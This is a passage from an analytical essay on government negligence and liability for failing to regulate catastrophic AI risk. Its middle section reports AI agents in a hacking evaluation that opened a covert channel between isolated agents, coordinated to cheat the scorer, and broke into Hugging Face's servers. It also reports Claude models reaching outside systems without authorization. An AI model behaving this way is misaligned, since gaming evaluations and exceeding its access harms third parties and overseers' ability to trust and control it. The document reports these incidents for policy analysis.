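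The other inputs are uncertain too. B includes the benefits that the public loses as well as what companies spend on compliance. If a rule caused a six-month delay in a treatment that saves 200 lives a year, the delay would lead to 100 deaths, as many as the rule was expected to prevent. Δp could even be negative, for instance if the rule drove development to a country with less careful companies. The rule would then fail the test however small B was.

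The formula is still useful because it shows how effective a rule would have to be to justify its cost. An incident-reporting requirement that costs $5 million in total would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the same disaster by 1 in 2.8 million. It is therefore much easier to show that a government is negligent for skipping a cheap measure than for refusing to set up an expensive licensing system. The harder it is to estimate Δp, the more the argument depends on what a government should do when it doesn't know the probabilities, which precautionary rules address.

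### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is the most detailed attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to global catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill at least five billion people. Its probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Together these come to at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. If these estimates are right, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

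Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might not come until the end of the decade, they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

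The package passes a cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions, and about 80 percent of the benefit would go to people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the ratio rises above 20.

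The weakest input is again Δp. Shulman and Thornley base their figure of 0.1 percentage points on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about the measures. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about one in 1,600, which leaves little room for error unless the less cautious assumptions are right.

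The risk estimates are also judgments, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge. They cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 5 percent, but they warn that answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. They also admit that the risk might be lower this decade than in later ones. Their sources mostly date from before 2023, when AI was far less capable than it is now, so the forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive are badly out of date, though this doesn't show whether the risk estimates were too high or too low.

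A bigger limitation for the question of regulation is that hardly any of the package is about AI, and the AI part includes no binding rules. Shulman and Thornley set aside up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance, about 3 percent of the costs they list. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics, which they think is worthwhile even if it only prevents outbreaks as bad as Covid-19. A package can pass a cost-benefit test because its best parts make up for its worst, but the AI research would pass fairly easily by itself. At $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage point of risk reduction, $10 billion is well spent if it reduces the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This is a good argument that the US government has spent too little on research, but showing that it was negligent not to regulate would require a separate estimate.

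### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Hand's formula has the same weakness as Kent's calculation about the collider, since a big enough loss can justify a precaution however unlikely the loss is. At $14.2 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of about $114 quadrillion, so a rule that reduced the chance of those deaths by one in a billion would be worth $114 million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion effect from no effect, so anyone who can imagine a way for the world to end could demand that the government spend $100 million trying to prevent it.

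A government should probably require some evidence for a risk, such as a known mechanism or a test result, before counting it, and check whether the proposed remedy might cause an equally unlikely disaster. This seems better than ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. With that threshold, a laboratory could divide a dangerous project into 1,000 experiments, each with a 1-in-2-million chance of disaster. The government would ignore every experiment, although together they would carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000.

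With AI, a single rule may reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly even when the overall risk is large. If that risk were 5 percent, a government would still have to consider it, even if one proposal would barely reduce it. Advocates of that proposal would need to justify it by more than the size of the risk.

### Judging after the event

Hindsight bias makes governments look more negligent after a disaster than they were, because people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the city had skipped the precaution and that a flood had followed, and more than half of them judged the city negligent.

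Fathom, an AI governance organization, worries about the same problem in lawsuits against AI developers. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and nobody agreed on which tests to use. A government could fairly make the same complaint. The best protection against hindsight bias is documents from before the disaster, which show what officials had been told and what they did about it.

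The absence of a disaster can mislead people. A government that ignores a 5 percent risk of disaster will look sensible if the disaster doesn't happen, but it was just as careless as it would have been if the disaster had happened.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

Two British public inquiries have examined in detail whether the state did enough before a disaster. By law, they could judge conduct but not decide anyone's civil or criminal liability, so their findings show how negligence works as a criticism of governments.

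Baroness Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry into Covid-19, which killed more than 225,000 people in the UK. In her *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) starts from the premise that the state's primary duty is to protect its citizens from harm, and concludes that the country's emergency planning failed them. Officials had planned for a flu pandemic that might kill 820,000 people, but their scenario for other new diseases assumed about 200 deaths, because they based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003.

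Hallett rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. She found that nobody could have predicted the particular virus, but officials could and should have considered that a new disease might cause a pandemic. This is the most important finding for AI, since a government will never know in advance exactly which model will cause a disaster or how. On Hallett's reasoning, it is enough that the general kind of disaster was foreseeable.

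She also set limits on what a state owes. She agreed with two expert witnesses that it would be unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on that scale, and she warned against overreaction as well as complacency. Unlike Hand, she thought planners should give less weight to a disaster's likelihood, which is hard to estimate, and more to its impact. That advice is sensible for preparation, because a laboratory network that can test millions of people is useful in many different pandemics, but it is riskier for restrictions, which burden people every day whether or not the disaster comes.

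The inquiry was much more exact about the harm caused by the government's response than about the harm caused by its poor preparation. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling indicates that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Hallett wrote only that better planning in the years before the pandemic might have avoided some of the losses. Failing to regulate AI is more like failing to prepare than like locking down late, so even a thorough inquiry into an AI disaster might never establish how many deaths regulation would have prevented. The second report also acknowledges that ministers often had no good options, which is a reason to count some of their errors as misjudgments rather than negligence.

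Hallett mostly blamed institutions. The Cabinet Office's emergency planners ran the risk assessments, the health department wrote the disease scenarios, and the Treasury helped assess the economic effects, but none of them made sure that anyone planned for a pandemic caused by a new disease. The head of emergency planning testified that her office lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. If so, she may have done a reasonable job with what she had. But the government as a whole could have given her more staff or divided the work differently, so it can be at fault even if she was not.

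An institution's fault doesn't excuse the people who run it. AOL's *Hancock and Hunt failed to prepare UK for pandemic, Covid inquiry finds* reports that Hallett also criticized two former health secretaries by name for not correcting the flaws. Ministers can reorganize their departments, and they could too easily escape blame by dividing responsibility among so many people that nobody could be held accountable.

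### The Grenfell Tower Inquiry

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found that the manufacturers had been dishonest about their products, but also blamed decades of failure by central government.

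The case against the government was unusually strong. In 2001, panels of this type burned violently in a large test for the government, which neither published the results nor tightened the rules. In 2009, a fire at another London tower block, Lakanal House, killed six people. A coroner later asked the government to review its fire safety guidance, but it had not done so by the time of the Grenfell fire. The inquiry found that by 2016 the responsible department was well aware of the danger from combustible cladding. It also found that a campaign to cut regulation had so dominated the department's thinking that officials delayed or disregarded even matters of life and death.

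The fault was again partly institutional. The official responsible for fire safety guidance failed to tell his superiors about serious risks he knew of. But he was fairly junior, and the department had supervised him too little. If the safety of every tower block in England depends on one person reporting the risks, whoever designed that arrangement is also at fault.

Grenfell is a closer analogy than Covid-19 for a failure to regulate, because private companies made and sold the dangerous product and the state had the power to stop them. It also shows that a government with plenty of rules can be negligent if it knows they don't work. But Δp was much easier to estimate for cladding than it is for AI. The government had seen the panels burn, safer ones were already on sale, and a ban on combustible panels would have removed most of the danger. Frontier AI has no equivalent safer product that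 a government could require. The comparison is more damaging to governments when they have a specific warning and an easy response, for example if tests show that a model gives expert help with a pathogen and nobody has the power to delay its release.

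## What governments can be said to know about the risk

No government has seen an AI catastrophe, even in a test like the one on the type of cladding used on Grenfell Tower, so officials have to rely on warnings, experiments and smaller incidents.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

An actor has actual knowledge of a danger if it is aware of the danger. It has constructive knowledge if it is unaware of the danger but would have discovered it by making the inquiries that a reasonable actor in its position would make. Lawyers say that such an actor "ought to have known". In a 1911 Massachusetts case, a woman slipped on a banana peel on a railway platform. She couldn't show that any staff had seen it, but it was black, dry and gritty, so it had probably been there long enough for careful staff to find it. The court let her claim succeed.

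A government has constructive knowledge of a danger if a reasonable inquiry would have found it, and it cannot then use its own ignorance as an excuse. For example, when President Trump revoked the order that made developers report their largest training runs, the federal government gave up a source of information. It cannot fairly claim ignorance of a danger those reports would have revealed. But it is answerable only for what a reasonable inquiry would have found, and reports about training runs would not reveal many of the dangers. The European Commission has been able to demand information from developers since August 2026, so it has less excuse for not knowing what they know.

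What a government should do also depends on exactly what it knows. It might know that AI could cause a catastrophe, that a catastrophe is likely, or that one could happen soon. If officials know only that a catastrophe is possible, they should at least investigate. They need better evidence to justify an expensive rule, and some reason to think that waiting is dangerous to justify urgent action.

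### What governments have said

Several governments have acknowledged the danger in writing. In May 2023, the Biden White House updated its national plan for AI research and development, which listed among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. That November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

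Politicians have also warned of this risk in speeches. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes two of them. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke of an "existential threat" at Davos in January 2024.

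These statements are good evidence that governments knew a catastrophe was possible, but they don't show that anyone in government had estimated how likely it was. A phrase in a research plan may mean only that its drafters thought the subject worth studying. A later administration can reasonably disagree with its predecessor's conclusions, but it can't claim that nobody had raised the issue.

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations advised them. The report concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a catastrophic loss of control but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards to new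 models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Any government could have read the report, including one that rejected its conclusions, so governments have had at least constructive knowledge of its contents since it was published in February 2026.

### Warnings from the companies

Company leaders have given governments much blunter warnings for years. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. No such attack has happened, but he was forecasting what AI would make possible. In an October 2026 reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology and had blocked potential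 attempts to misuse them for bioweapons.

Four nonprofits collected many such warnings when they sued five AI companies in San Francisco in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper, which called it plausible that developers would build AGI by 2030 and that AGI could cause harms severe enough to destroy humanity. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

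The plaintiffs chose alarming quotations, and one of them, OpenAI chief Sam Altman's remark about the end of the world, dates from 2015. Critics also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. The stock market filing is less likely to be publicity, since it could put investors off, but lawyers list every risk they can think of in such filings so that shareholders can't complain later. None of these warnings establishes the true odds. Amodei's 25 percent is a well-informed person's guess, and "really, really badly" could mean several things.

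Frontier AI developers have told governments that the technology might be catastrophic. A chemical company that told its regulator its own factory might cause a catastrophe would expect an inspection, whatever its motives for saying so. According to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, more than 1,000 of the developers' employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

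### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organization. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

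On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to capture a "flag", a code that shows it broke into its target. OpenAI had accidentally given some of the agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found that they could pass messages through a store of software packages they all used, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days.

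Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate any flag without doing the task. But they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. One agent coordinated the work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that other people's test runs stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. The next morning, the same agent found that uploading a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. By that afternoon, another agent could run its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, although they acknowledged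 in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind it had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. It is therefore hard for OpenAI to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. It is much less clear that any government could have foreseen it, because the warning signs were inside a private company and the main model involved was an unreleased prototype.

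But governments could have foreseen the general kind of incident. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers an assessment that found AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission. That warning was enough by the standard Hallett applied to Covid-19.

Sam (2026), a newsletter writer, suggests in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that the break-in may show only slapdash security, or may even have been a publicity stunt. The security was certainly poor, and OpenAI blamed it as well as the models' behaviour. But this should hardly reassure a government, because a company that can't contain its agents is dangerous even if better security would have stopped them.

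The incident shows that large groups of agents can coordinate, get past controls and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. It doesn't show that agents would try to kill people or seize power. These agents acted mostly to get a passing score, their attempts to tamper with transcripts targeted the scorer rather than people, and nobody died. Whether such behavior could lead to a catastrophe is still a matter of judgment.

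Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes four smaller incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing as bad or worse. Companies learn about some incidents only when they look for them, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

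### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes its own estimate of the risk from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists limitations, including that its models may have hidden abilities or may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis written for security professionals, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

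Both supporters and opponents of regulation can cite METR's October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

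These findings mean that in July a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's misaligned models was probably unlikely, but that this judgment will not stay true for long. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, they become less safe as they improve. A government that relied on the July judgment as a reason to do nothing would therefore need to know how fast the models were improving. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

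In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that this kind of risk was very low.

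The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may justify withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a government, which could receive it in confidence. Since METR has said publicly that this evidence exists, a government that never asks for it will struggle to claim it had no way of knowing.

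### What experts believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, with answers from 2,778 people in late 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and the median answer was 5 percent. Some participants answered a version about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10 percent.

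The surveyed researchers gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general. These answers can't both be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the researchers evidently didn't have a firm probability in mind. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and they answered before the events of 2026. The survey is still useful evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but not of how high the risk is.

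In Severin Field's more recent and much smaller survey of 111 AI experts (2025), 78 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Someone could agree with this while thinking that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, so the result is even weaker evidence about probability.

Advocates sometimes claim more than a survey shows. In a 2022 survey, over a third of language researchers agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Druzin and colleagues cite this survey and write that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or higher. But it did not ask for the odds of extinction, and the 10 percent seems to come from a different survey with different participants.

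Some experts reject the extinction scenarios. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea that AI would soon become dangerously powerful was "complete B.S." He argued that language models can't really reason or plan, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. His doubts about planning look much weaker now that agents have organized an attack lasting several days. His point about domination fits the Hugging Face incident better, since the agents were pursuing a score. But they still broke into another company, so AI may not need a desire for power to do serious damage. Other sceptics, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt.

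Experts who agree about current models can also disagree about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. A government that asks experts only whether existing chatbots are dangerous could get a reassuring answer from someone who is deeply worried about later models.

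Governments know that a catastrophe from advanced AI is possible, and they have had official notice of this since 2023. They also know that AI agents can already do some of the things a loss of control would involve, and that models are improving quickly. Neither governments nor anyone else knows that a catastrophe is likely.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. A roulette player who bets on one of 37 numbers can calculate the risk exactly. A government deciding about frontier AI faces uncertainty, because it has no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds and the technology changes every few months.

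Some statisticians reply that a person can always form a probability. They argue that someone who would rather bet on an AI catastrophe than on a roulette number must think the catastrophe has a probability above 1 in 37. That may be true of one person, but a government has no obvious way to choose between different people's probabilities.

Uncertainty about a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, though officials sometimes treat it that way. An official who can't rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000 may not be able to rule out 1 in 20 either. Hand's formula is hard to use when the odds are unknown, so people have proposed other rules for such decisions.

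### The precautionary principle

The best known of these is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The weak form says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment, contains a version limited to "cost-effective measures". The strong form says that a government must restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe, even if the evidence of harm is speculative and the cost of restriction is high.

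Hardly anyone rejects the weak form. People buy fire insurance without being certain that their house will burn down. But the weak form only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and a government could accept it and still decide that a particular rule isn't worth its cost.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk. They start from the weak form of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty cannot justify inaction, and rely partly on the view that the principle belongs to international law. Their conclusion also requires that some available measure would help enough to justify its drawbacks. Without that premise, the argument rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction, but a government may still have another good reason not to act.

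The strong form would supply the missing obligation, but, as Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005), it forbids everything, including regulation. A model might help someone make a pathogen, but banning it might delay a vaccine and so cause deaths. Under the strong form, the government could neither allow the model nor ban it.

Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the dangers. People can easily picture an engineered plague but can't name the patients who would die because a drug arrived two years late. Those patients are no better off if a law caused the delay, which counts against the defence that the principle applies only to new technologies and not to laws.

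### Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein proposed a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for cases where the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Under this rule, a government should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, an approach decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein limited the rule by requiring the government to consider the dangers of acting as well as those of not acting, prefer cheaper ways of getting the same protection, and pay attention to who bears the costs.

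Suppose a government is deciding whether to require tests before a company gives a new model access to its internal systems. The worst outcome without the tests is an escape that kills ten million people, while the worst outcome with them is a delay that costs developers $2 billion. If officials have no idea how likely the escape is, under the principle they should require the tests. Someone confident that the chance was one in a billion would disagree, but the principle applies only when the probability is unknown.

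The principle is much harder to apply to a complete halt in AI development, because a halt could also lead to many deaths. Amodei has argued that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, argued in 2026 that developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and AI might greatly extend their lives.

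The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that maximin makes sense when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and can accept that option's worst outcome. A testing rule can meet these conditions, since a company's lost profits matter little compared with ten million deaths, but a halt to AI development probably can't if the forgone gains include cures for cancer.

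Maximin may not favour a halt. If AI could help stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, then extinction is the worst outcome with or without a halt. The policies tie, and the only way to choose between them is to judge which makes extinction more likely, a judgement that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

Governments can still make a rough estimate of how much a halt would have to reduce the risk to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 3 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-year halt would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2,700. This estimate leaves out future generations, whose existence would strengthen the case for a halt, and Bostrom's hope of much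 longer lives, which would weaken it. Someone who accepts the median answers in the Grace survey might find such a reduction plausible, while someone who agrees with LeCun would not.

Most proposed rules would cause far fewer deaths than a halt. Researchers can still use existing models to look for drugs while a new model undergoes a month of tests, and a duty to report incidents delays no research. For measures like these, the worst outcome of regulating is mostly wasted money, so Sunstein's principle supports them even though nobody knows the odds.

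## Whether a government can be sued for failing to regulate

Victims of an AI disaster would usually lose if they sued a government for negligence, even if it should have taken a cheap precaution against the disaster. In common law countries such as the United States, England and Australia, most such claims fail before a court considers whether the government was careless, either because the state is immune or because it owed the victims no duty of care. French and Japanese courts have been more willing to award damages against the state for failing to make rules, and Dutch courts have ordered a government to do more about a danger that still lay mostly in the future.

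### Omissions and core policy

In England, the rule that people have no general duty to rescue strangers also applies to public authorities. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the emergency number to report that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. Call handlers gave the call too low a priority, and he killed her before the police arrived. The UK Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence. Since the police owed no duty to a woman who had asked for their help, ministers are very unlikely to owe one to the millions of people who might some day be victims of an AI attack.

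Core policy immunity is a separate obstacle, which prevents courts from reviewing high-level government policy choices for negligence. In *R v Imperial Tobacco* (2011), cigarette makers argued that Canada's federal government should share their liability because officials had encouraged smokers to switch to low-tar brands. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim, holding that core policy choices are protected unless they are irrational or made in bad faith.

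Ten years later, in *Nelson v Marchi*, the same court let a claim go ahead against a city whose workers had ploughed snow into a bank beside some parking spaces. A woman had badly injured her leg trying to cross it. The court considered how senior the decision-makers were, how they had reached the decision, how far it concerned budgets, and whether a judge could assess it by objective criteria. Clearing snow was routine work, but if a cabinet had actually decided not to regulate frontier AI, that decision would be core policy on almost any reading of these factors. A government that had never discussed the matter would have a weaker claim to immunity, although the victims would still have to show that it owed them a duty of care.

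### The Federal Tort Claims Act

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' torts as a private person would be "under like circumstances". This wording is a problem for anyone suing over a failure to regulate, because private people don't make regulations.

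The act also excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if officials abused their discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes the two-step test that courts use to apply this exception:

1. Did the conduct involve judgment or choice? If a law or regulation told the employee exactly what to do, the exception does not apply. Army officers who left a gate open at a flooded crossing lost its protection because a regulation required them to lock it.
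2. Was the choice of a kind that could involve policy? The Forest Service kept its immunity when a fire spread to private land, because deciding how to fight a fire means weighing cost, public safety, the safety of firefighters and damage to resources.

A failure to regulate AI would almost certainly pass both steps. No federal statute orders an official to issue rules on catastrophic AI risks, and deciding whether to issue them means weighing safety against innovation and cost. The Supreme Court has also applied the exception to regulators. After a fire on a Varig airliner killed 123 people near Paris in 1973, the airline and victims' families argued that American officials had negligently certified the aircraft. In 1984 the court held that the exception protected the officials' decision to rely on spot checks, so it surely also protects a decision not to inspect at all.

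Under the first step, an agency can lose its immunity if it binds itself to a procedure and then ignores it, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it let pipeline protesters use federal land without the permit its own rules required. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies can therefore expand the government's liability by writing mandatory regulations. A government with no AI rules is thus less exposed to lawsuits than one that has strict rules and sometimes breaks them.

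### Invented policy reasons

The second step favors the government more than it may seem to, because the policy reasons don't have to be real. In *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, Gregory Sisk (2025) gives the example of a 370-pound mountain goat in Olympic National Park. Park staff knew for four years that it was menacing hikers, and one of them warned in writing that it might be only a matter of time before it hurt someone. In 2010 it gored Robert Boardman, who bled to death.

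When his widow sued, government lawyers argued that visitors liked to see mountain goats. But the park had classified the goats as a non-native species that staff could eradicate if the animals endangered the public. The government won anyway, because the appeals court required only that the decision be "susceptible to a policy analysis". The government won 69 of the 78 cases that Sisk counted under this approach.

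Sisk argues that the statute protects only decisions "based upon" a discretionary function, so an official must actually have made a policy judgment. This seems right, because the exception is meant to stop judges from second-guessing policy judgments, which they can't do if nobody made one. His reading would help victims sue a government that had never thought about AI. It would help much less against the current federal government, since a judge might well accept the general policy of restraint in President Trump's December 2025 order as a policy judgment, even though the order barely addresses catastrophic risk.

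### *DeShaney* and the Constitution

A victim might instead sue under the Constitution, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of life without due process of law. The Supreme Court ruled out most such claims in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua DeShaney. They recorded the boy's injuries but left him at home. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

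The court ruled six to three that the county had not violated Joshua's rights. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the due process clause limits what the state may do to people and does not guarantee them safety from one another. The state has to protect people it has locked up, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves, but Joshua was in his father's custody. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the court went further and held that a woman had no constitutional right to have the police enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had killed their three daughters.

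Rehnquist also observed that the county had not created the danger or made Joshua more vulnerable to it. Many lower courts have since allowed claims when officials did create or increase a danger. If Congress overrode a state's AI safeguards that would have stopped a later attack, the victims could argue that Congress had made them more vulnerable. They would probably still lose, because courts usually require officials to have shown shocking indifference to a fairly specific group of people. Sovereign immunity would also bar a claim for damages against the United States itself, and, as Sisk notes, the Supreme Court has made it much harder to sue individual federal officers for violating the Constitution.

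### *Pabai v Commonwealth*

An Australian case shows that even strong evidence may not overcome core policy immunity. Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai are elders from Boigu and Saibai, two low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. In 2021 they sued the Commonwealth, Australia's national government, on behalf of all Torres Strait Islanders. Rising seas had flooded townships, contaminated farmland with salt and damaged burial grounds. The islanders were finding it harder to practise Ailan Kastom, their customs, traditions and beliefs.

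They argued that the Commonwealth owed them a duty to take reasonable steps to protect them from climate change. This duty would have required the Commonwealth to set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions consistent with holding global warming to 1.5°C, based on the best available science, and to take the measures needed to reach those targets.

In *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Michael Wigney of the Federal Court of Australia accepted most of their factual claims. He found that climate change had ravaged the islands and threatened humanity, and that the government had known of the danger for some time. He also found that the government paid "scant if any regard" to the best available science when it set emissions targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021, but that a new government took some account of the science when it set a more ambitious target in 2022.

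He still ruled against the islanders, mainly because emissions targets are core policy. Higher courts had held that such decisions are unsuitable for a duty of care because judges have no proper criterion for deciding whether they are reasonable. A judge can work out whether a target fits the science, but a government also has to consider jobs, energy prices and public spending, and the law of negligence gives judges no way to weigh these against a degree of warming.

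Wigney thought the claim would have failed even without this rule. The standard of care the islanders proposed was too strict, because a reasonable government could consider economic, social and political factors as well as science. The islanders also could not prove causation, because the extra emissions from Australia's low targets would have raised global temperatures by an almost immeasurable amount. And Australian negligence law did not allow compensation for the loss of Ailan Kastom.

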